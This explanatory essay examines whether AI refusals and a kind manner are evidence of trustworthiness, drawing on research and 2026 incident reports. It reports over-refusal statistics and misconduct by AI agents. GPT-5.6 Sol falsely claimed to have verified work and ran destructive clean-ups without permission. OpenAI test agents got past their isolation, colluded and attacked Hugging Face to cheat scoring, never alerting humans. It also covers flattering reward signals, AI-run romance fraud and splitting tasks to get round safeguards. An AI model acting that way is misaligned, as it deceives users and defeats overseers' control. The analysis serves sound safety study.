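Someone with good judgement turns down bad requests and agrees to good ones, so counting refusals can show good judgement only if some of the requests deserve help. Most tests of over-refusal use harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test, in which users want to break a rule that is unjust or absurd, comes from someone with no right to impose it, or allows for a justified exception. For example, a tenant might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families.

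Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and automated checks removed any in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. A control group of requests concerned fair rules. The researchers sent all 1,290 requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the responses. A response counted as a refusal if it left the user unable to do what they had asked about, even if it expressed sympathy or suggested a legal route.

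The models refused 75.4% of requests to get round bad rules and about 96% of requests to get round fair ones. They were somewhat sensitive to the difference, but a refusal was weak evidence that a rule was fair. If half of all requests concerned fair rules, a refusal would raise the probability that the rule was fair from 50% to only 56%. If a model helped, that would be much stronger evidence that the rule was bad, raising the probability from 50% to 85%.

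Models often discussed what might be wrong with a rule and then refused anyway. They considered whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of their responses about bad rules, compared with 4.5% for fair ones, and in 56.5% of their refusals about bad rules. These percentages imply that models helped about 26% of the time when they had considered this and 23% of the time when they hadn't, so considering it made little difference to whether they helped.

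The 57.5% may include responses that considered an objection to a rule but rejected it, so it doesn't measure how many recognised the rule as bad. Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's classifications and found that it too often credited models with considering the objection, so the share that did consider it is probably lower than 57.5%.

Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests about fair rules. Someone who saw only its help with an absurd rule might credit it with good judgement, when it was mainly more permissive. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 8% to 11% of requests about bad rules. Letting the full-sized GPT-5.4 reason before answering made no difference.

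Pattison and colleagues regard these refusals as a failure of moral reasoning. A defender of the models could reply that the models have only the user's account, and that anyone who wants to evade a fair rule can describe it as unfair. Many of the refusals may also have had another basis, since GPT-5.4 marked about 70% of them as raising a separate harm, such as the physical danger of bypassing a safety mechanism, though it overcounted these too. But when requests about bad rules called for no dangerous knowledge, the models still refused 59.6% of them, so caution about dangerous information explains only part of the pattern.

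The woman could try something similar by telling the chatbot that her doctor has halved her dose and asking whether she can split the tablets. If it refused again without asking about the tablets, it would probably be reacting to the subject rather than to her situation.

### Knowledge of its own limits

A chatbot that says it doesn't know something may seem like one that will always admit when it is unsure. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, provide a way to check. They gave 13 models from 2024 a set of 5,000 short factual questions that another model had written from Wikipedia pages. The researchers assumed that the models had seen Wikipedia in training, so they counted every refusal as a mistake. These are the results for five of the models:

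| Model | Questions wrongly refused | Wrong answers, when it answered | Correct answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of all 13 models, but it refused 56.77% of the questions it should have been able to answer. GPT-4o rarely refused and gave the most correct answers, but it also gave about 43 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 12 for Llama 3.1 405B. Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the user has somewhere else to ask.

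Claude 3 Sonnet refused as often as Llama 3.1 405B, but its answers were wrong about twice as often. A user who saw only how often each model refused for lack of knowledge could not have told which one's answers were more reliable.

The refusals may still have reflected some self-knowledge. Llama and Claude models refused more often when the topic was obscure, and a model doesn't retain every fact in its training data, so some of the "wrong" refusals were probably honest. In a rough comparison of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the newer one attempted 32 more of every 100 questions than the older one but got only 10 more right. We would expect this if the older model had mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, although the two models may differ in other ways.

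The same model can also be cautious in one task and not in another. Llama 3.1 405B declined half of the short questions that Bang and colleagues asked, but only 9% of those that called for a paragraph or more. About 43% of the claims in its longer answers had no support in Wikipedia. The questions that called for longer answers avoided the most obscure topics, which may explain some of the drop in refusals. But someone who had seen only how the model handled the short questions might well expect it to be just as careful in an essay.

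Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they refuse. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether models writing code would refer to software packages that don't exist. Refusal rates ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting. The study counted empty replies as refusals, so the higher figure may include malfunctions as well as cautious refusals.

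Refusals also improve one of the study's two scores, the share of all replies that contain an invented package. Suppose two models each invent a package in 10% of the programs they write. With those refusal rates, one would score 9.9% and the other 6.8%, even though their code would be equally unreliable. A better test of self-knowledge would be to have each model answer the questions it had refused and count the wrong answers.

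### Whether its actions match its words

In a chat, refusing to give instructions usually means withholding them. If a model refuses to give a recipe for a poison and its reply doesn't contain one, it has done what it said. But when a model carries out a task, its actions may not match what it writes. It can write that an action is forbidden and take it anyway, or take it without mentioning it.

False reports of completed work are one example. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its monitored reasoning indicated that it knew it had not. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had inserted the expected result.

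A model's stated intentions can mislead too. OpenAI also tested Sol on tasks where its tools were unavailable. In some cases Sol's written reasoning included a plan to be open about the problem, but its final reply presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

Training could make mismatches between what a model says and what it does harder to spot. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, meaning a way of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and someone who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which it had done. Training a model to refuse carries a similar risk, because raters reward the words of a reply. The model could learn to express disapproval more often without becoming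 less willing to help with harm. That would fit the weak relationship between moral language and compliance in Li and colleagues' comparison of refusals.

A model's refusals may not be a fixed trait, even in chat. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that whether two small models expressed a refusal depended partly on their persona.

### Conduct without supervision

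In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, on hacking exercises. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents trying to pass by other means found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

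METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, so that the agents could cheat.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually continued anyway. One agent acknowledged the problem and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in about 1,300 records in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it alerted one.

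One agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the idea because it would be unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had suggested it dropped the plan. Anyone who saw only the veto would probably have thought the agent that cast it was principled, but METR considers it likely that this agent took part in the attack.

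METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they found its analysis unreliable. Their finding that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds comes from a sample of 10 to 30 records, though they searched all the records for attempts to alert humans.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had published Sol's system card on 9 July, two days before the main attack, so readers could already compare its behaviour in chat with its behaviour as an agent. In a test using difficult chat prompts, Sol avoided disallowed content about as well as earlier models, except for gore. Both refusals and safe partial answers pass this test.

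OpenAI also estimated how Sol would behave in ordinary use. It had Sol and the previous model, GPT-5.5, write new replies at the end of past ChatGPT conversations, and did much the same with coding tasks from inside the company:

| Setting | Behaviour | Sol compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Disallowed content overall | About the same |
| Chat | Concealing uncertainty | 10% less |
| Chat | Misrepresenting whether it had finished the work | About 30% less |
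| Coding agent | Serious actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to | More often |

On these measures, Sol was as safe as its predecessor in chat and somewhat more honest, but it behaved worse as an agent. OpenAI reported both findings, but the coding problem didn't show up in the chat results. In one coding task, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI says such behaviour remained rare, but advises people to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

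An outside test had found signs of the same problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that Sol took shortcuts so often that METR could not give a clean score for how long a task Sol could complete. The result was 11.3 hours if shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

Chat tests and agent work differ in ways that could explain the gap. A model that refuses a request in chat has usually finished its job, whereas an agent that declines to break a rule may have to leave its task undone. In its report on the incident, OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed had never been solved by any model. It also found that agents joined the message exchange more often when they had more room to reason. But OpenAI runs its chat safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for most use, as it explained in an August update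 on GPT-5.6.

Training may have widened the gap. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned credit by getting into parts of its environment it was not supposed to use. This behaviour became more common as training went on. Teaching the model to decline harmful requests in chat would not necessarily have corrected it.

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents in the incident ran without the safeguards its customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company's normal product instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than 100-fold. This is a good reason not to expect a customer's agent to behave the same way. But it also means that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and monitoring around it, which a user can't assess from how the model refuses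 a request in chat. The defence also doesn't cover every case, since the clean-up of the wrong machines happened during ordinary work at OpenAI.

### What refusal rates do measure

Refusal rates on harmful requests measure one kind of safety, which is how often a system gives dangerous help to someone who asks for it. In Li and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with harmful prompts about four times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. That difference matters if the danger comes from the user, whatever either model would do when working alone. Refusals can also be useful without stopping every harmful attempt. OpenAI argues that severe harm usually requires a chain of successful steps, so blocking one of them can be enough to prevent it.

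These rates are also practical to measure. Researchers can put the same few hundred prompts to every new model and compare the results. By contrast, METR's study of a single incident took six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits, and the investigators still had to leave several questions open.

A high refusal rate can mislead on its own, because a system that refused everything would score perfectly. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those that scored better on safety also tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of 0.89). Much of the difference in safety scores may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers a system does give. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models gave worse answers, although their refusal rates hardly changed.

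Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot that won't help customers misuse medicines. It should check how often the chatbot refuses requests for that kind of help, and how often it refuses ordinary questions about side effects. If the pharmacy also wants the chatbot to reorder stock and update patients' records, it needs results from tests in which the chatbot does similar work, has access to records it shouldn't open, and sometimes can't finish the job without opening them.

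## How can a trustworthy manner be used against people?

Anyone who runs a chatbot can make it sound kind and principled with a few lines of instructions, whatever they intend to do to its users. A swindler working alone has to keep up the kindness himself and may slip when he is tired or bored, but a chatbot can be equally kind to thousands of people at once, for weeks. Kind wording also fails as a costly signal in Jordan and colleagues' sense, because a fraudster can produce it about as easily as an honest company can and may have more to gain from it.

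### Drawing out personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a chatbot's approach affects how much people tell it about themselves. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of four kinds of chatbot, each built on freely downloadable models. The benign kind just chatted. The direct kind kept asking for personal details, and the helpful kind answered the user's question before asking for them. The sympathetic kind also answered first, but it expressed empathy, told stories about other people and assured users of confidentiality. Participants chose their own topics and learned the full purpose of the study only afterwards.

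The researchers used software to count the personal details in each conversation. They also checked some participants' answers against the recruitment site's records and found 40 people who had given false ones:

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Trust, compared with the benign chatbot | People found giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Lower | 16 |
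| Helpful | About as many as the direct one | Lower | 17 |
| Sympathetic | More than the benign one, fewer than the other two | No significant difference | 4 |

People gave the most details to chatbots they trusted less. Similarly, donations to the charity chatbot Alex did not track how much people trusted its personas. But the count of details includes false ones, which a data thief doesn't want. The sympathetic chatbot asked for information about as often as the direct and helpful ones, yet no participant reported feeling uncomfortable with it, whereas users showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot.

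Sympathy may not be the whole explanation. The sympathetic chatbot's questions also followed more naturally from what the user had just said, whereas the others might ask someone who wanted career advice for a name and age. Zhan and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of a kind tone from that of a relevant question. The details people gave most often were fairly ordinary, such as age, hobbies and country, and they mentioned health or income less often.

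Conversation itself seems to make people less guarded. More than 90% of people who talked to a chatbot that sought personal data disclosed some, compared with 24% of those who saw a form asking for details in return for a more personal chat. The woman with the blood pressure tablets might leave a medical questionnaire blank but tell a chatbot her age, her prescription and where she works while describing her dizziness.

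A pleasant voice may have a similar effect. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 voice assistant users, published in October 2026. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities had no direct link to perceived risk. Andrew Chen, who led the research, says a friendly voice makes people trust a system and forget about security. The survey can't establish that, because worrying less about security may be what leads people to enjoy their assistants more.

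### Romance fraud in an experiment

In a common form of romance fraud, the fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a person and a language model could build the necessary trust. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in real fraudsters' methods, and the other was an AI. The conversations were all platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake platform.

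The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also trusted the AI more overall. Its lead was clearest on emotional trust and felt connection, and was not statistically significant on reliability. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener".

In a group of 22, those percentages mean about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. An exact test for paired answers would find the difference significant only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred the AI's app. The human partners also lacked a professional fraudster's months of practice, and nobody risked any money. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep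 up a convincing friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would defraud people more successfully than a criminal.

Participants thought the AI was a person, so their trust doesn't show that they would have thought an AI had good character. A fraudster has a reason to hide that an AI is writing, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the same replies higher on moral trust when they believed a human had written them.

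Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-fraud conversations through popular filters for harmful text, which flagged none of them. A fraudster's friendly messages look much like a friend's, so the wording contained little for a filter to catch.

### Real cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio based in China that used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 per person. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

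About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to send messages, make video calls and follow users on social media. A suspicious user who got a video call from one of them would have been right to conclude that the match was human. But the call couldn't show whether the match was honest, and in fact the match was working for the studio, with another AI model suggesting what to write.

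No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion product. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but kept up the pretence. Anthropic has since banned the accounts.

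OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote some messages with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series *Frontline*, includes the account of a man whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar and who posed online as a 28-year-old woman. His records showed that he had targeted about 50,000 people in a month. He used software built on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini.

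These cases show what criminals do with AI and on what scale, but not how many people trusted the personas or whether fewer would have if humans had written every message. The laboratory studies have comparison groups but no real victims, so we can't tell from either kind of evidence how much extra money criminals make because of an AI's manner.

### What AI adds to an old crime

OpenAI points out that romance fraud worked long before chatbots. Fraudsters already had scripts, invented life stories and training in how to offer emotional support. Even in the WhatsApp experiment, participants trusted the briefly trained human partners somewhat more than they said they trusted people in general.

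Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or alongside scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 they asked 34 of them about AI, who all said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to adjust the tone of their messages, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Nobody described an AI running a whole scam. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

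So far, AI has mainly helped scam workers write faster, more fluently and in more languages. Clumsy phrasing used to be a warning sign, but a worker can now write fluent, affectionate messages in a language he doesn't speak. AI could also replace many of these workers. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging that comes before the request for money. The dating apps suggest that some operators already automate more than the insiders described, at least where users pay for the conversation itself.

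Americans' losses to romance scams rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion, according to FBI data in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. That figure includes scams without any AI, and nobody can yet say how much of the increase is due to AI. Chatbots also help potential victims. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

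### Shifting moral judgements

A chatbot can also influence what people think is right. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. For four scenes, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenes once more about two weeks later.

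| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that the shifts grew stronger, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed much less consistently.

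The design makes it hard to say how much of the shift came from persuasion. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway. Ratings of the comparison scenes started near the middle on average, so they were less likely to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but comparing scenes that started with the same rating would be a more direct check. Participants also never discussed the comparison scenes, so just thinking about a scene for five minutes may account for some of the change.

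The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's manner, so it can't show that friendliness made the arguments work. But participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Equal ratings are weak evidence for that, because someone can notice an argument and still like the one making it. The ratings do suggest that users who rely on feeling put off to detect a manipulative chatbot may miss it.

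### Could a refusal be staged?

A dishonest operator could also use refusals to make a chatbot seem principled. Suppose a supplement company has its chatbot refuse to advise a customer on dosage, then recommend one of the company's products once she has decided that the chatbot is careful. The company would lose nothing by refusing, since it never wanted to give that advice, but she couldn't know that.

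None of these experiments on personal data, fraud and moral judgement tested a staged refusal. The closest example is Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot, which falsely claimed to have a principle when it assured people of confidentiality. The chatbot also used empathy and stories, so the effect of the assurance alone is unknown.

Research on sincere refusals leaves it unclear whether a fraudster could gain a victim's trust by having a chatbot stage a refusal. People trusted a robot far more when it refused a dangerous order than when it obeyed, so a staged refusal might work if the danger were obvious. However, Nahar and colleagues found that admitting ignorance did not make a system's other answers more believable. People also usually dislike being refused, so the fraudster could easily lose the victim. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot refuse a minor improper request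 in some conversations but not others, then ask everyone for the same personal details.

### Do scolding refusals stop people who mean harm?

Some users are looking for harmful help. A scolding refusal might shame them into giving up, provoke them into trying again, or send them to a system with weaker safeguards. There is very little evidence on which of these happens. Zheng and colleagues' participants found flat refusals more appropriate when they imagined having a malicious motive, but the motive wasn't real, and they rated replies without deciding what to do next. Li and colleagues suspected that condescending replies provoke arguments, but had no data on users.

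Some determined people switch to another model when one blocks them. Anthropic found that a platform serving life scientists automatically used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another company's system, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

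Others stay and change their approach. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the operator split the work into smaller tasks. Russian-speaking users did something similar after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

These reports don't compare one wording with another. In some cases a separate filter stopped the request, so the model's tone played no part. Investigators are much more likely to notice people who persist than people who give up after one refusal, so the cases can't show how often refusals deter anyone. Driving someone to another system can still reduce the harm. One researcher working on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that help to be mainly clerical.

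Developers could study the effect of wording by randomly varying how a model refuses clearly harmful requests, then recording whether users rephrase, ask for something else or leave. Developers would still not know whether the users who left had given up or were asking another chatbot.

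## What does misplaced trust do to oversight, and what corrects it?

Ordinary users help keep AI systems in check, but judging a system by its manner can make them worse at it. Companies train models on users' ratings and look at ratings again before releasing a new version. Users also report faults, check answers, approve what agents do, and pressure companies and lawmakers. The clearest case of this oversight going wrong involves ratings. Tools for checking answers have the most direct evidence of the possible remedies.

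### Five ways users oversee AI

Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets has decided that her chatbot is kind and principled. She might give a thumbs-up to a comforting answer that happens to be wrong, and see no need to look it up. If she found the mistake later, she might forgive it without reporting it. If the chatbot could also order her prescriptions, she might approve an order after reading only its summary. All of this is plausible, but some of it has much better support than the rest:

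| What users do | How judging by manner could weaken it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rate answers | Pleasing answers beat accurate ones | Experiments, and a model that OpenAI withdrew |
| Report faults | A kind manner hides or excuses the fault | Mostly argued |
| Check answers | A conversational style makes false claims more believable | An experiment on belief, though it is only argued that people check less |
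| Approve an agent's actions | A courteous summary takes the place of inspection | Argued from cases |
| Press companies and lawmakers | Contented users see less need for rules | Argued |

The evidence on whether users report problems is mixed. None of Zhan and colleagues' participants reported feeling uncomfortable with the sympathetic chatbot that collected their personal details, and people rarely complain about something that doesn't bother them. But users complained loudly when ChatGPT became too flattering in 2025.

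People in the EU can now also complain to a regulator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a tool that lets anyone report suspected violations to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The tool covers only cases that the office alone handles. Going by the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a small companion app built on another company's model would usually fall to national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for this work.

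The worry about agents is based on incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reported work as finished when it had not verified it, so a user who relied on its summary could have approved work that was never done. EU guidelines set a useful standard for a different task, reviewing AI-written text before publication. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that a review counts only if the reviewer is competent to judge the content, has the information and time to do so, and has real authority to reject it. Someone who approves an agent's work because the agent has always been courteous may have the authority to reject it but lack the competence, information and time to judge it.

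Public pressure shows little sign of fading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states this year. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A chatbot's pleasant manner could still direct this pressure at the wrong faults, because people notice rudeness more easily than a wrong dose. The pressure could also fall on the wrong company, since Manoli and colleagues found that sabotage by one AI assistant lowered people's opinion of AIs in general.

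### How ratings can reward flattery

A developer can end up with a flattering model without ever deciding to build one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main steps:

1. Users rate replies, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The developer turns the ratings into a reward signal, which is a way of scoring new replies.
3. During training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them using several signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
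4. The developer adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.
5. Before release, a small number of users try the new model, and the developer looks at their ratings and how much they use it.

The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest criticism of someone's business plan scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the criticism scores 0.82 and the flattery 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattery scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. This switch happens once approval counts for more than about 43%, so a developer can cause it by adding a signal that looks useful in its own right.

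Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

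Users' approval, which had helped to shape the model through ratings, then affected the decision to release it. Most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it sided with the users. A trial that measures whether people are pleased is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

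Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had the right aim but was not measuring whether the model met it.

Other users helped correct the mistake. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after finishing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault reached many of them. A subtler change might have lasted much longer, because users would have had less to object to.

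OpenAI's account is good evidence that ratings can favour agreeable answers, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company called it an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It did not report training the same update without the new signal. The experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeing replies higher for integrity and were more inclined to return, and voters on Chatbot Arena penalised refusals. A developer who trained on either set of judgements would reward agreement.

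OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. It would do less about mistakes they never discover, since they can be satisfied for years with a chatbot whose answers they don't check. OpenAI's later promise to treat problems of honesty and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, gets closer to the cause.

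### Distrusting a blunt system

People can also reject a reliable system because they dislike its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were generally more accurate than their warm ones, so someone choosing between them by tone would probably pick a less accurate model.

Distrusting a chatbot helps people when it leads them to check its answers, but harms them when they guess instead. Suppose a blunt chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user on her own would get 60 right. If she followed it every time, she would make 10 mistakes. If she distrusted 30 of its answers because of its tone, regardless of whether they were right, and relied on her own judgement for those, she could expect 19 mistakes. If she looked up those 30 answers in a reliable source, she would make only about 7.

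Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did slightly worse than the model when they overruled it, which suggests that guessing is a risk. However, the questions were hard, and the participants were not reacting to bluntness. Preferring an agreeable chatbot can also cause social harm, since in Cheng and colleagues' study a chatbot's agreement made participants less willing to apologise.

### Why not just make chatbots colder?

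Warmth has benefits that accuracy tests don't measure. Someone who is embarrassed about a symptom or afraid of being judged may stop asking questions if the first reply is curt. The woman with the tablets might never mention her dizziness to a brusque chatbot, which then couldn't tell her which symptoms need a doctor. The risk is even greater for people in distress, which is why clinical guidance on self-harm recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

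Most of the support for this comes from clinical practice and from what people say about chatbots. For example, participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found the friendly chatbot encouraging. Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot offers indirect support, because a manner that gets people to share personal details without discomfort would help a nurse taking a medical history as well as someone trying to steal data.

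So a good remedy should correct what people believe about a system while still letting it be kind. Possible remedies vary widely in how well they do this.

### Making it easy to check

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable, and whether giving people a way to check it helps. They told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a sample prompt, received an answer containing false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style, and then rated the assistant's credibility.

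The researchers also randomly gave people one of four ways to check the answer:

- no way of checking it
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click if they wanted to

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This information included the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar trace the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style made this belief less active, so people had one less reason to be cautious.

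The warning icon was not enough to offset the effect. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it, and they were less likely to accept the false claims.

People who choose to click may already be more sceptical than those who don't. Suppose half of users would rate a false claim 3 out of 7 and the other half would rate it 5. If only the first half clicked, and clicking changed nobody's mind, those who clicked would rate the claim two points lower than those who didn't. Comparing everyone who had a button with everyone who had none avoids this problem, because people were assigned to those groups at random. So does requiring everyone to click. McVerry reports that people who were able to verify were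 more sceptical, but gives no separate figures for the required and optional buttons. Some of the optional button's apparent benefit may therefore come from who chose to click it.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A useful tool should make people doubt false answers and feel surer of true ones. If it merely made people suspicious, it would lead them to reject good advice. The less conversational style might also make correct answers less believable. Repeating the experiment with both true and false answers would settle this.

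Liao and Sundar's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the flood experiment, in which a warm style made an assistant slightly less persuasive. Even the plain version of that assistant was conversational and answered each person's own questions. Sundar thinks people trust conversational answers because they seem tailored to what was asked, which has little to do with praise or emojis. The result is also consistent with the finding that friendliness alone barely changes ratings of integrity, because Liao and Sundar measured belief.

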